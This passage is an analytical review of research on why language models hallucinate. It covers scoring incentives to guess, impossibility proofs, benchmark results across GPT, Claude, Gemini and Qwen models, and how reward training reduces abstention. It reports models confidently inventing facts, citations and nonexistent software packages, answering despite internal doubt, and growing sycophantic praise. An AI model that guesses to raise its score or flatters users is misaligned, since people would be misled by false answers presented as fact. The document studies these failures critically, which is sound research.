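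Telling the GPT-5 model to guess also raised its share of wrong answers from 20.8% to 76.7%, although its capability was the same in both tests. If its other answers stayed roughly the same, the extra guesses were right only about 9% of the time, which suggests that it had mostly been abstaining on questions it would have answered wrongly. A guess made on request may not count as a hallucination, but the 56-point gap between two runs of one model is larger than most of the gaps between models that led people to blame intelligence for hallucination.

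The arithmetic behind the argument about incentives is convincing. It is harder to say how much of the hallucination in released models these incentives cause, because developers do not publish how they weigh accuracy against errors when they choose a model. OpenAI released the small GPT-5 model even though it scored below o4-mini on accuracy, so the incentive cannot be overwhelming.

### Tests that state their penalty

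Most tests that penalize wrong answers don't state the penalty in the question, so the model can't take it into account. Kalai and colleagues propose "open-rubric" tests, which state the scoring rule in the question. The same model could then guess when wrong answers carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high, much as students do in exams with different rules. The researchers suggest adding such rules to the main benchmarks instead of creating more hallucination tests, which developers can ignore.

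In February 2026, they tried this on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 to see whether a simple method for reducing hallucination would raise or lower a model's score. With this method, the model answers each question twice and then judges whether the two answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer, and otherwise it abstains. The table shows each model's average score per question without and with the method.

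| Model | Accuracy, scoring rule not stated | Accuracy, rule stated | Penalty of 1, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The method reduced wrong answers but lowered every model's ordinary accuracy. When the rule was stated, the method improved every model's score, both with and without a penalty for errors. Part of the gain in the middle column comes from a change in the method. When errors carried no penalty, the researchers had the model choose the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.

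Stating the penalty in the question also changed behaviour when the models did not use the checking method. With a penalty of 1, GPT-5 scored 0.05 when the question did not mention the penalty and 0.18 when it did. But with penalties of 3 and 9, all four models did worse without the method than if they had never answered, scoring below zero even though the questions stated the penalty.

These results show how a test ranks methods, not whether training a model on open-rubric questions would reduce hallucination in ordinary use, because the experiment included no such training. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that tests without a stated scoring rule are closer to real life, since users rarely tell a chatbot how confident it should be before answering.

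### Proofs that hallucination is inevitable

Other research aims to prove that no language model can avoid hallucination. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) contains the best-known proof. It defines a formal world in which every input has exactly one correct output, given by a function f that a computer could calculate. A model hallucinates if, however long it trains, its output differs from f's on at least one input.

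Their proof uses the diagonal argument, which the mathematician Georg Cantor introduced to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. They list all the models as h0, h1, h2 and so on, counting each stage of training as a separate model, and all possible inputs as s0, s1, s2 and so on. They then define f so that its value on s0 differs from h0's output, its value on s1 differs from h1's output, and so on. Every model is therefore wrong at least once. Every model is wrong on infinitely many inputs if f's value on each input differs from the outputs of all the models up to that point in the list. For example, f(s5) would differ from the outputs of all the models from h0 to h5.

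The mathematics is sound, but Xu and colleagues define f, the function that the proof treats as the truth, so that it contradicts the models. The proof therefore shows that no model can match every function that somebody might call the truth, which is a much weaker claim than that every model is wrong about the actual world. Xu and colleagues argue that the result also applies to the real world because the formal world is part of it. That does not follow for ordinary questions, because f may not correspond to anything that people ask.

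Their examples of hard problems are more persuasive. One is to list every string of a given length that uses only two letters. The list doubles each time the length increases by one and has over a million entries at length 20, so a model whose computing time grows more slowly will fail once the strings are long enough. Another is to decide whether one statement of first-order logic follows from another, which no algorithm can do in every case. These limits apply to any computer program, intelligent or not.

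A model can abstain, but the formal definition counts "I don't know" as a hallucination because it differs from the one correct output. In their discussion, however, Xu and colleagues accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates. They maintain that any model that answers some questions outside its training data will hallucinate in some formal world. As a simple counterexample to the broader claim, OpenAI's preprint describes a system that has a calculator and a database of answers to a fixed set of questions, such as the chemical symbol for gold, and says "I don't know" to everything else. This system still hallucinates in some formal world, but that may be a world where 3 + 8 is not 11.

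Later versions of the proof also count refusal as failure. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) gives the example of asking a model for a grammatical sentence it cannot generate, and treats silence as a failure to complete the task. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes a dilemma in which a model must either hallucinate or refuse, which makes it incomplete. A model that refuses is limited, but it has not presented a falsehood as fact.

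Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, works out what remains of the impossibility once abstention is allowed. For a consistent formal theory of arithmetic to which Gödel's incompleteness theorem applies, no program that always gives a reply can answer "yes" to every provable sentence and "no" to every disprovable one, even if it may abstain on all other sentences. A program that always replies and never makes a mistake must therefore abstain on some sentences that the theory can prove or disprove. Perfect reliability is possible, but it limits how many questions a system can answer. This limit disappears for simpler theories, such as arithmetic with addition alone.

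Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept that a model may be wrong on infinitely many inputs, but point out that an infinite set of inputs can still be extremely improbable. For example, there are infinitely many possible questions longer than a million characters, and almost nobody asks one. They prove that training on enough good data can bring the probability of a hallucination as close to zero as one likes. The amount needed could be far more than anyone can collect, so the proof doesn't predict how often real chatbots will hallucinate. It does mean that a diagonal argument cannot explain why a chatbot gets an ordinary question wrong.

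### What the theory implies for more capable models

Of the terms in the inequality for pretrained models, the misclassification rate depends most directly on how good the model is. This rate falls as a model learns spelling, grammar, arithmetic or letter counting, and the lower bound on errors falls with it. For arbitrary facts missing from the training text, the rate stays high however good the model becomes. The ratio of valid to false texts depends on the kind of question, so improving the model does not change it.

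The singleton rate is a property of the training text, so the theory gives no reason for a large model to invent more birthdays than a small one trained on the same text. More text may not lower the rate much. Kalai and Vempala note that in many datasets, the share of items that appear exactly once stays constant as the dataset grows. Search can supply some facts that a model doesn't remember, but accuracy scoring still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing.

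Calibration is the one way in which better prediction could seem to increase hallucination. As δ shrinks, the floor on the error rate rises towards the singleton rate. Kalai and Vempala write that even an ideal "super-intelligent" model should be expected to hallucinate if its goal is predictive accuracy. This is the closest the theory comes to the claim that intelligence causes hallucination, but the cause is the model's goal. An invented sandwich order can be a good prediction of what somebody might write and still be false as a report. The same model could avoid the error if post-training gave it a different goal, but it would then be less well calibrated as a predictor of text.

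The impossibility proofs do not show that more capable models make more errors either. Xu and colleagues say that a larger model can capture more complex functions, which reduces hallucination on the problems within its reach but leaves the rest unsolved. The incentive to guess applies to both weak and strong models. If both always answer, the stronger one gives fewer wrong answers because more of its guesses are right. A model that is better at maximising its score may guess more consistently when only accuracy counts, but for the same reason it should abstain more consistently when errors are penalised.

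In some cases, learning more could temporarily increase a model's errors. OpenAI gives the example of a question in Māori. A small model that has learned no Māori can answer "I don't know", while a model that has learned some has to estimate how likely its answer is to be correct. The second model could give more wrong answers than the first until it learns more Māori or becomes better at judging its confidence. OpenAI adds that being calibrated takes much less computation than being accurate, so even a model with patchy knowledge could in principle recognise its limits.

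## Whether larger and newer models hallucinate less

Researchers found that better models were sometimes less truthful well before the headlines of 2025. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) cites two examples. TruthfulQA, a benchmark that Lin, Hilton and Evans released in 2021, asks questions that many people get wrong because of a common misconception. Larger models scored lower on it because they imitated the misconceptions. In 2024, Zhou and colleagues reported in *Nature* that larger models with more training to follow instructions avoided fewer questions and gave more wrong answers. The first problem comes from learning the training text well, including its false parts, and the second from answering questions that an earlier model would have avoided. Since then, most comparisons have favoured larger and newer models, but the second problem still occurs in some of the best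 ones.

A model's size is its number of parameters, the adjustable values in the network, so a 7B model has seven billion. Larger models tend to be newer, so comparing models by size often partly compares them by age.

### Long answers with citations

*HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested models in conversations that began with one of 950 questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. A second language model played the user and asked two follow-up questions. The tested model had to cite sources for its factual claims.

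An automated judge then took up to five claims from each reply, looked up the cited sources (in full text where possible) and checked whether each source existed and supported the claim. A claim that failed either check counted as a hallucination. For programming, the judge looked for nonexistent software packages and functions, and counted the whole reply as a hallucination if it found even one. The table gives averages over the four subjects.

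| Model | Without web search | With web search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 85.1% | not tested |
| GPT-5-mini | 75.9% | not tested |
| GPT-5 | 71.8% | not tested |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 64.8% | not tested |
| GPT-5.2 | 58.8% | not tested |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 53.8% | 38.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79.5% | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65.6% | not tested |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0% | 30.2% |

The rate falls with size in both families. (Haiku, Sonnet and Opus are Anthropic's models in order of increasing capability.) It also falls from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2, by 13 points without reasoning and 11 points with it. The drop from GPT-5's 71.8% to GPT-5.2 Thinking's 53.8% is larger because it combines a newer model with reasoning.

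Size helped more in some subjects than in others. Between GPT-5-nano and GPT-5, the hallucination rate fell by about 25 points on legal questions and 21 on programming, but by only 6 on research papers and less than 3 on medical guidelines. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5 had nearly the same rate on the medical questions, at 92.7% and 92.8%.

A true statement counts as a hallucination if the cited source does not support it, so a rate of 85% does not mean that 85% of the model's statements were false. Without web search, the model has to recall both the fact and the document that contains it. On research questions, GPT-5.2 Thinking gave a faulty reference for 28.1% of its claims, but 73.8% failed the content check. The typical error was therefore to cite a real paper for a detail it does not contain, which a user would have to read the paper to notice.

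On research questions, web search reduced Opus 4.5's faulty references from 38.6% to 7.0% and GPT-5.2 Thinking's from 28.1% to 6.4%. Unsupported content fell from 83.9% to 29.5% for Opus but only from 73.8% to 51.6% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. Fan and colleagues think the difference comes from the kinds of sources the two models found. GPT retrieved more research papers, many of them PDF files that the models could not open, while Opus cited more encyclopedic pages. In two cases, error rates were slightly higher with search: GPT-5.2 Thinking's rose from 33.5% to 35.6% on legal questions, and Opus's rose from 25.7% to 29.0% on programming.

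More reasoning effort had an uneven effect. On the legal questions, GPT-5.2's hallucination rate was 46.4% with no reasoning, 28.8% with low effort, 33.5% with medium and 25.7% with high. Opus 4.5's rate stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at every setting. Both models cited many more sources as effort increased, with Opus going from 734 different sources at low effort to 1,073 at high. The rate is a share of claims, so a longer answer can contain more false claims even when the rate stays the same.

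### Impossible programs and invented packages

*Refusing the Impossible* (Dasu, Kundu and Tan, 2026) shows more clearly which errors become rarer as models get larger. The study tested 17 models with published parameters, from 6.7B to 671B, on 270 programming requests that no program can satisfy and 91 similar requests that one can. Some of the impossible requests contradict a mathematical result, such as a request to count exactly the distinct items in a data stream of any length using a fixed amount of memory. Others name a plausible software package, function or setting that does not exist. The correct response to an impossible request is to point out the problem, and writing the code anyway counts as a hallucination.

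Across all models, 54% of replies to impossible requests were hallucinations. The table gives the rates by model size. Its last column covers only invented packages of shared code for the programming languages JavaScript (npm registry) and Rust.

| Model size | Number of models | Theoretically impossible | Plausible but nonexistent | Invented npm and Rust packages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B or less | 4 | 84% | 88% | 100% |
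| 14B to 32B | 8 | 49% | 71% | 90% |
| 80B or more | 5 | 32% | 61% | 85% |

One request was for help with the npm package "dotenv-vault-lite", which nobody has published. DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest model in the study, replied with an installation command, a list of options and a security tip. Sixteen of the 17 models failed on this request. Such answers can be dangerous because an attacker can publish a malicious package under an invented name and wait for programmers to install it.

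The difference between the columns is roughly what the statistical theory of hallucination predicts. Textbooks explain why some programs are impossible, and a model that learns the principle can apply it to new cases. No such principle determines whether somebody has registered a particular package name, and hardly any text lists unused names.

The size groups also differ in age. The four smallest models date from 2023 and 2024 and the five largest from 2025 and 2026, so better training may explain some of the improvement. Comparisons within families give mixed results. OpenAI's gpt-oss models with 20B and 120B parameters, which Dasu and colleagues consider the cleanest pair, both hallucinated on 46% of the impossible requests. But in Qwen2.5-Coder, a 2024 family from Alibaba, the rate fell from 69% at 7B to 37% at 32B. Its successor Qwen3-Coder had a higher rate at nearly the same size,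 56% at 30B, although it uses only 3B of its parameters for any one token.

MiniMax-M3, a large model with 428B parameters, was much better at spotting invented names. It hallucinated on 31% of the plausible requests and 50% of those for npm and Rust packages. It left 28 of the 361 prompts unanswered because it used its whole output allowance on reasoning. With eight times the allowance, it finished 23 of them.

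Models also hallucinated more when a request asked for an example for internal documentation (64%) than when it came from someone learning the language (43%). This effect of how a request is framed may help explain an apparent conflict with *HALLUHARD*. In a separate test of 350 short questions, Fan and colleagues found that models abstained more often on invented artworks and papers than on real but obscure ones. Their questions asked about the item itself, while the programming requests asked the model to use the package as if it existed. An invented artwork may also be easier to recognise than a package name made of ordinary programming words.

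### Which known weaknesses have disappeared

Repeating old experiments on new models avoids relying on a single benchmark. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) retested 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models from eight developers, released from July 2024 to September 2026. For each finding, they fitted a trend over release dates and compared the effect in September 2026 with the original one. They classed a finding as expired if a fifth or less of the original effect remained.

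By that standard, 22 findings had expired, 17 had weakened, eight had persisted and three had become stronger. The expired findings include fabricated citations and miscounted letters. In 2023, Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, for short literature reviews and found that 55% of the works it cited were fake. Given the same prompts, GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invented a citation, though some other models still did.

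Newer models still invent package names and hallucinate in niche subjects, but less than older ones did, which agrees with the programming study. Three findings grew stronger, though none is about stating falsehoods as fact. Newer models favour their own writing more when they act as judges, give more praise that follows the user's preferences, and are worse at producing random numbers.

These results are good evidence that particular hallucinations have become rarer, but weaker evidence about the cause. The trends are measured by release date, not size or capability, and developers may have trained their models against the best-known failures. A finding can also go out of date while the effect stays strong in individual models. UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references*, which summarises a report in *Nature*, notes that the analysis appeared as a blog post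 without peer review.

The number of invented citations in circulation can rise even if models produce fewer per answer. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers and found a sharp rise in nonexistent ones after language models came into wide use. A conservative estimate is 146,932 nonexistent references in 2025 alone. Maxim Topaz, who studies medical AI at Columbia University, attributes the rise to wider use of language models, including older ones, according to UA.News. The rise does not by itself show that the latest models are worse.

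### Errors that compound within an answer

*Reliability Scales Inversely* is the most direct challenge to the view that size helps. Its abstract opens with the claim "Bigger language models are less reliable." Chakrabarti had 11 models from three families write long answers from memory, without reasoning first. One test was on biographies, another covered many subjects, and a third, WildHallucinations, used topics from real chatbot conversations. A version of Claude with web search checked the claims. For each model, Chakrabarti estimated the share of claims that were unsupported at the start of an answer and by what proportion that share had grown by the end.

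The table shows his results for Alibaba's Qwen3 models on the many-subject test. The last column is the starting share multiplied by its growth, and it is only approximate because the two estimates come from different statistical models.

| Model size | Supported claims overall | Unsupported at the start | Relative growth by the end | Unsupported at the end (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 37.1% | 63.0% | 13.9% | 72% |
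| 1.7B | 51.7% | 38.3% | 48.5% | 57% |
| 4B | 59.3% | 26.5% | 86.6% | 49% |
| 8B | 65.0% | 21.2% | 96.6% | 42% |
| 14B | 68.7% | 18.7% | 82.1% | 34% |
| 32B | 75.2% | 11.1% | 152.8% | 28% |

The share of unsupported claims rises over the course of an answer, and the relative increase is about eleven times as large for the biggest model as for the smallest. But the biggest model makes fewer unsupported claims at the start, at the end and overall. For every model from 1.7B parameters upwards, the share rises by about 15 to 23 percentage points, with no clear trend by size. The relative increase is larger for bigger models mainly because their starting share is lower.

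The smaller model had little room to get worse, which exaggerates the contrast further. The paper's largest figure, a 39-fold increase in degradation, seems to come from the biographies, where the share of unsupported claims grew by 5.8% for the 1.7B model and by 229.6% for the 32B model. The 1.7B model started with 90.1% of its claims unsupported, so that share could not have grown by more than 11%.

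Size helps less on WildHallucinations. By the same calculation, about 92% of the 0.6B model's claims at the end of an answer are unsupported, compared with 70% for the 14B model and 85% for the 32B model. The largest Qwen3 model starts its answers better than the others but loses most of that advantage by the end. Its overall share of supported claims, 37.1%, is also below the 14B model's 42.3%.

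The paper is more convincing about how errors spread. After a supported claim, the chance of an unsupported one was 74% in the 0.6B model and 29% in the 8B model. After an unsupported claim, the chance was 1.08 times as high in the 0.6B model and 1.71 times as high in the 8B model, which suggests rates of about 80% and 50%. The larger model therefore made fewer errors in both situations, but its chance of making one depended more on whether the previous claim was supported.

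Chakrabarti also tested whether the choice of words after an error causes later errors. He ran a stronger model alongside each tested model and compared the probabilities they gave to possible next tokens. He then lowered the probability of tokens on which the two models disagreed unusually strongly, without changing their average disagreement. This removed 35% to 74% of the unsupported claims in the rest of the answer, in six models from the three families. That is fairly strong evidence that some errors come from earlier word choices and not just from missing knowledge. The method has limited use as a remedy because the stronger model must run at the same time.

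The repeated errors in *HALLUHARD* look similar. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a first reply reappeared in later replies, and hallucination rates rose over the conversation in the subjects that required citations. Rates fell in programming, which Fan and colleagues attribute to conversations narrowing from a broad task to a specific problem.

### Errors that somebody else supplies

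*PHRBENCH* (2026) tests how models perform when a prompt contains a falsehood. It pairs each of 460 questions on chemistry, biomedicine, physics and programming with true background information or one of several false versions, which might contradict a scientific rule, misreport a condition of the problem or bring in an outdated theory. It then compares the accuracy of 18 models with true and false background.

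On average, the false background lowered accuracy by 7.7 percentage points, and several of the more capable models lost more. GPT-5.2 fell by 16.9 points, from 61.6% to 44.7%, while the small Qwen2.5-1.5B fell by 4.0 points, from 24.6% to 20.6%. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the loss grew steadily with size.

A model that answers few questions correctly has less accuracy to lose, so the proportion lost is a useful check.

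| Model | True background | False background | Points lost | Share of correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 24.6% | 20.6% | 4.0 | 16% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 44.5% | 38.0% | 6.5 | 15% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 46.8% | 39.6% | 7.2 | 15% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 52.2% | 44.2% | 8.0 | 15% |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.0% | 43.8% | 2.2 | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 48.5% | 41.0% | 7.5 | 15% |
| Qwen3-235B | 58.2% | 47.4% | 10.8 | 19% |
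| GPT-5.2 | 61.6% | 44.7% | 16.9 | 27% |

The effect of size almost disappears in the Qwen2.5 family but remains in the Qwen3 family. GPT-5.2 was the most accurate of the 18 models with true background, but with false background it lost more than a quarter of its correct answers, and five other models did better, including the older and smaller GPT-4o-mini. GPT-5.2's answers averaged only about 45 tokens, so it probably wrote out little reasoning first. Weak models can be just as vulnerable. Mistral-7B, the least accurate model, lost 26% of its correct answers.

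This weakness matters when one AI system's output becomes another's input, but it differs from the one reported in the headlines. The falsehood comes from the prompt, so a model that uses it is relying too much on its source, not inventing a fact. *PHRBENCH* reports that larger models also correct the false background more often, although corrections that lead to the right answer remain fairly rare. Larger models may make more use of whatever the prompt contains, both to reason from it and to find errors in it.

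### A year of AA-Omniscience

AA-Omniscience has covered most leading models since late 2025. Newer models can look worse on it than on any other test, because knowing more does not by itself lower a model's AA hallucination rate. Readers can calculate the other published figures, at least approximately, from any two of them.

In the first round, only three models had a net score above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, reached 4.8. By April 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led Jackson and colleagues' leaderboard with 33. In September, GPT-6 Astra led their updated list with 44. Version 1.1 followed in October, and Artificial Analysis ranks Gemini 4 Carbon first on it with 54. The table follows some of the models most relevant to hallucination. "About" and "at most" mark values calculated from the published ones.

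| Model | Results from | Correct | Wrong | AA hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2025, version 1 | about 39% | about 49% | 81% | about −10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026, version 1 | 57% | about 37% | about 86% | 20 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026, version 1 | at most 65% | at most 21% | at most about 60% | 44 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026, version 1 | 67% | about 24% | about 73% | 43 |
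| Claude Fable 5.1 | version 1.1 | 68% | about 22% | about 69% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | version 1.1 | about 59% | about 5% | 11% | 54 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | version 1.1 | at most 48% | 2% to 4% | 4% | at most 46 |

Out of every 100 questions, GPT-5.5 answered about 18 more correctly than GPT-5, with about 12 fewer wrong answers and 6 fewer abstentions or partial answers. But its AA hallucination rate was about five points higher, because it was slightly less likely to decline when it lacked the answer.

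The next model in OpenAI's series, GPT-6 Astra, instead hallucinated less than GPT-5.5. It was not among the three most accurate entries in September, so its accuracy was at most 65%. Its net score was 44, which means it answered at most about 21% of the questions wrongly and had an AA rate of at most about 60%. Both limits are well below GPT-5.5's figures. The small grading update of August 2026 came between the two sets of results, but it is unlikely to account for a difference of that size.

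Claude Fable 5.1 gives the most correct answers of any model on version 1.1, but it also gives a wrong answer to roughly two-thirds of the questions it does not get right. Gemini 4 Argon almost never gives a wrong answer. It probably gives fewer correct answers as a result, since an accuracy much above 48% would have put its net score among the top three. Argon is the better choice unless the user can easily check the answers, in which case Fable 5.1 is better.

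Fable 5.1's net score rose three points between the two versions of the benchmark, but the question sets differ, so the rise does not show that the model improved. Even within one version, Artificial Analysis tests many models at several reasoning settings, and the setting that gives the highest accuracy does not always give the highest net score.

### Whether capability and abstention go together

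The AA rate does not fall steadily as accuracy rises, as it would if more capable models were also better at declining to answer. GPT-5.5 was the most accurate model in April but had a rate of about 86%, while Grok 4.20 had the lowest rate that month, 17%. The lowest rate in September, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that must have abstained on nearly all the questions it could not answer, so a model can have a low rate while knowing very little.

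Gemini 4 Carbon is a strong model with a low hallucination rate. It answered about 59% of the version 1.1 questions correctly, nine percentage points less than Fable 5.1, but gave only about a fifth as many wrong answers. It abstained or answered partially on more than a third of the questions, compared with about a tenth for Fable 5.1. Which model scores higher depends on the penalty for wrong answers. With no penalty, Fable 5.1 leads by nine points. If each wrong answer deducted three points instead of one, Carbon would score about 45 and Fable 5.1 about 2.

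These models come from different developers, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of capability. But it does show that a model with more knowledge doesn't have to guess more.

The programming study found a closer link between capability and refusal. CodeLlama 7B, from 2023, refused 3% of the impossible requests, while the two best models refused 60%. All 17 models together wrongly refused only one of 1,547 requests that a program could satisfy. Stronger models also gave more warnings when they hallucinated. In the three models with the lowest hallucination rates, 29% of hallucinations came with a note that the package might not exist or the task might be impossible, compared with 4% in the two oldest models. Dasu and colleagues suggest that models learn to notice a suspicious request before they learn to act on that suspicion.

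The two tests seem to disagree because a model abstains only if it detects that it lacks an answer and has been trained to decline in that case. Recognising that a program is impossible takes knowledge of computer science, which larger models have more of. On AA-Omniscience, the questions have real answers and the instructions already tell models to abstain when unsure, so abstaining depends more on the threshold for answering set in post-training.

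Comparing many pairs of older and newer models from the same developer would best separate the two. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) attempted this with a score for epistemic honesty calculated from a model's behaviour alone. The study registered eight pairs in advance but could use only four, partly because one older model was no longer available. The newer model scored higher in all four, with the largest gain from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-5.4-mini. Even four improvements out of four give a p-value of 0.125, so the result is consistent with newer models being more honest about what they don't know, but the sample is too small to establish it.

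## What training for reasoning does to false answers

Developers turn a language model into a reasoning model partly by training it on problems whose answers a program can check, mostly in mathematics and programming. Usually, a correct final answer receives a reward of one, and anything else, including "I don't know", receives zero. Guessing therefore scores better on average than abstaining, as it does on tests that count only accuracy. Unlike a test score, however, a training reward directly changes the model.

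### How the reward discourages abstention

In a common training method called GRPO, the model writes several answers to the same problem, and a program gives each one a reward. The method then compares each answer with the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a model writes ten answers to a hard problem. One is right, five are wrong and four are "I don't know". The table compares the usual reward with one that deducts a point for a wrong answer.

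| Answer | Number | Usual reward | Advantage | Reward with penalty | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 | 1 | +3.00 | 1 | +2.11 |
| Wrong | 5 | 0 | −0.33 | −1 | −0.90 |
| "I don't know" | 4 | 0 | −0.33 | 0 | +0.60 |
| Average of the six guesses | | 0.17 | +0.22 | −0.67 | −0.40 |

Under the usual reward, a guess scores 0.17 on average and an abstention scores 0, so the model learns to guess more. With the penalty, a guess scores -0.67 on average, so the model learns to abstain more on problems like this one.

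If none of the ten answers in the group is right, the usual reward is zero for all of them and the model learns nothing from the problem. The reward therefore discourages abstaining only on problems where a guess sometimes succeeds. We can't infer from this arithmetic alone whether the model will also stop abstaining on questions that have no answer.

### Models before and after training

In experiments it did. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four small models (1.5B to 8B parameters) on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems with the usual reward. Every problem came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model did not know the answer. They then tested the models on three sets of unanswerable questions, two in mathematics and one about facts.

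On the unanswerable word problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct abstained 30% of the time before training and 8% after it. Across the four models and three tests, eight of the twelve abstention rates were 1% or lower after training. The paper's headline figure, a fall of more than 80%, is relative to abstention rates that were already low.

In one problem, somebody erases a number from a list of consecutive positive integers, and the remaining numbers average 35 7/17. The researchers had removed the information that the list starts at 1, so the erased number could be 7, if the list runs from 1 to 69, or 37, if it runs from 27 to 44. A model with the usual training assumed without basis that the list had 18 numbers and answered 37.

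*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) found a similar effect in larger models. The benchmark has more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. One gives a dog's prescription in milligrams per kilogram and asks for the dose, without giving the dog's weight. The researchers compared two reasoning models, a 70B model from DeepSeek and the 32B model s1.1, with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average, and they did worse even in mathematics and science. A small language model judged whether each reply was an abstention and agreed with human labels 88% of the time, so small differences on this benchmark are not very informative.

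Both reasoning models were trained to imitate worked solutions from a stronger reasoning model, and neither was itself trained with reinforcement learning. Such solutions nearly always end in an answer, so imitation alone could teach a model to give an answer nearly every time.

Tülu 3 provides more direct evidence about the reward because its developers published the model from each stage of post-training. Abstention mostly improved during the first two stages, which used example answers and then preferences between answers, but fell after the third, which used checkable rewards. On questions with missing context, however, abstention had already dropped sharply in the first stage.

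The reasoning often contained doubts that the final answer left out. The judge found many more expressions of uncertainty when Kirichenko and colleagues had it read the reasoning as well. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise reports that reasoning models have internal signs that a problem is unsolvable but fail to act on them. At least part of the failure seems to be that models register doubt but answer anyway.

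### Which training stages matter

In *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared released reasoning models with their non-reasoning counterparts on SimpleQA and TriviaQA, another test of factual questions. They grouped the reasoning models by whether post-training for reasoning taught them to imitate worked solutions, used rewards, or did both. The table gives two examples from each group.

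| Training | Reasoning model | SimpleQA: correct | TriviaQA: correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, then rewards | DeepSeek-R1 | 23.8% → 28.5% | 76.8% → 79.0% |
| Imitation, then rewards | GLM-4-Z1-32B | 8.4% → 9.0% | 68.1% → 70.8% |
| Rewards only | MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 4.9% → 1.8% | 45.4% → 15.5% |
| Rewards only | DAPO-Qwen-32B | 9.7% → 5.9% | 64.1% → 58.5% |
| Imitation only | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 7.2% → 3.9% | 63.2% → 47.2% |
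| Imitation only | R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 21.9% → 16.9% | 74.1% → 75.2% |

All four models trained with both stages improved on both tests, by 0.6 to 4.7 percentage points. Models trained with only one stage mostly got worse. Yao and colleagues conclude that the full sequence reduces hallucination and that either stage alone increases it.

Their figures measure only accuracy, so they support a narrower conclusion. A model can lose accuracy by giving more wrong answers, by abstaining more or by never finishing. Some of the losses came from responses that never finished. DeepMath-Zero, which had only the reward stage, repeated one invented line of television dialogue until it ran out of space and gave no valid answer. The comparison is also between finished products with different training data, and for Qwen3-32B it is between two modes of the same model.

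Studies may disagree partly because they use different measures. A model can gain accuracy from the full training sequence and still give more wrong answers if it starts answering questions on which it used to abstain. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) finds that reasoning models can hallucinate more on simple tasks that need little reasoning. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes growing evidence for a general increase in hallucination, but treats the effect of the full training sequence as disputed.

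### Terms and events that do not exist

*PHANTOMBENCH* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) tested 21 models on more than 60,000 invented terms and names, such as "entermolecule chemistry" and the "Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival". A program made them by recombining parts of real ones and kept only those with no match in a collection of 2.3 trillion tokens of text. Because the terms and names refer to nothing real, Jung and Gonen count any reply other than an abstention as a hallucination. The table gives the hallucination rates for invented terms by type of question.

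| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | When did it originate? | Where? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b, low effort (reasoning) | 4.1% | 54.8% | 55.0% | 72.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b, medium effort (reasoning) | 2.4% | 41.0% | 30.5% | 43.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 32B distilled version (reasoning) | 9.4% | 67.0% | 43.1% | 59.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33.3% | 87.3% | 69.3% | 85.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 5.6% | 10.9% | 5.6% | 6.5% |
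| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.3% | 26.4% | 0.9% | 3.6% |

The reasoning models usually recognised that a term was invented when asked whether it existed, but often supplied a meaning, date or place for it when the question assumed it was real. They made the same kind of error on the mathematics problems with missing numbers, making up whatever the question seemed to require.

The reasoning models did worse than most of the others, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. The two reasoning model families differ from the ordinary models in many other ways, and Gemma 3, an ordinary model, had the worst results in the table. Larger models did not reliably do better either. Among the Qwen3 models, rates mostly fell up to 14B parameters and then rose at 32B, and Llama 3 had a higher rate for meanings at 70B (50.9%) than at 8B (26.4%). However, Llama 3.1 8B also abstained relatively often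 on real terms, so its low rates partly reflect a general tendency to abstain.

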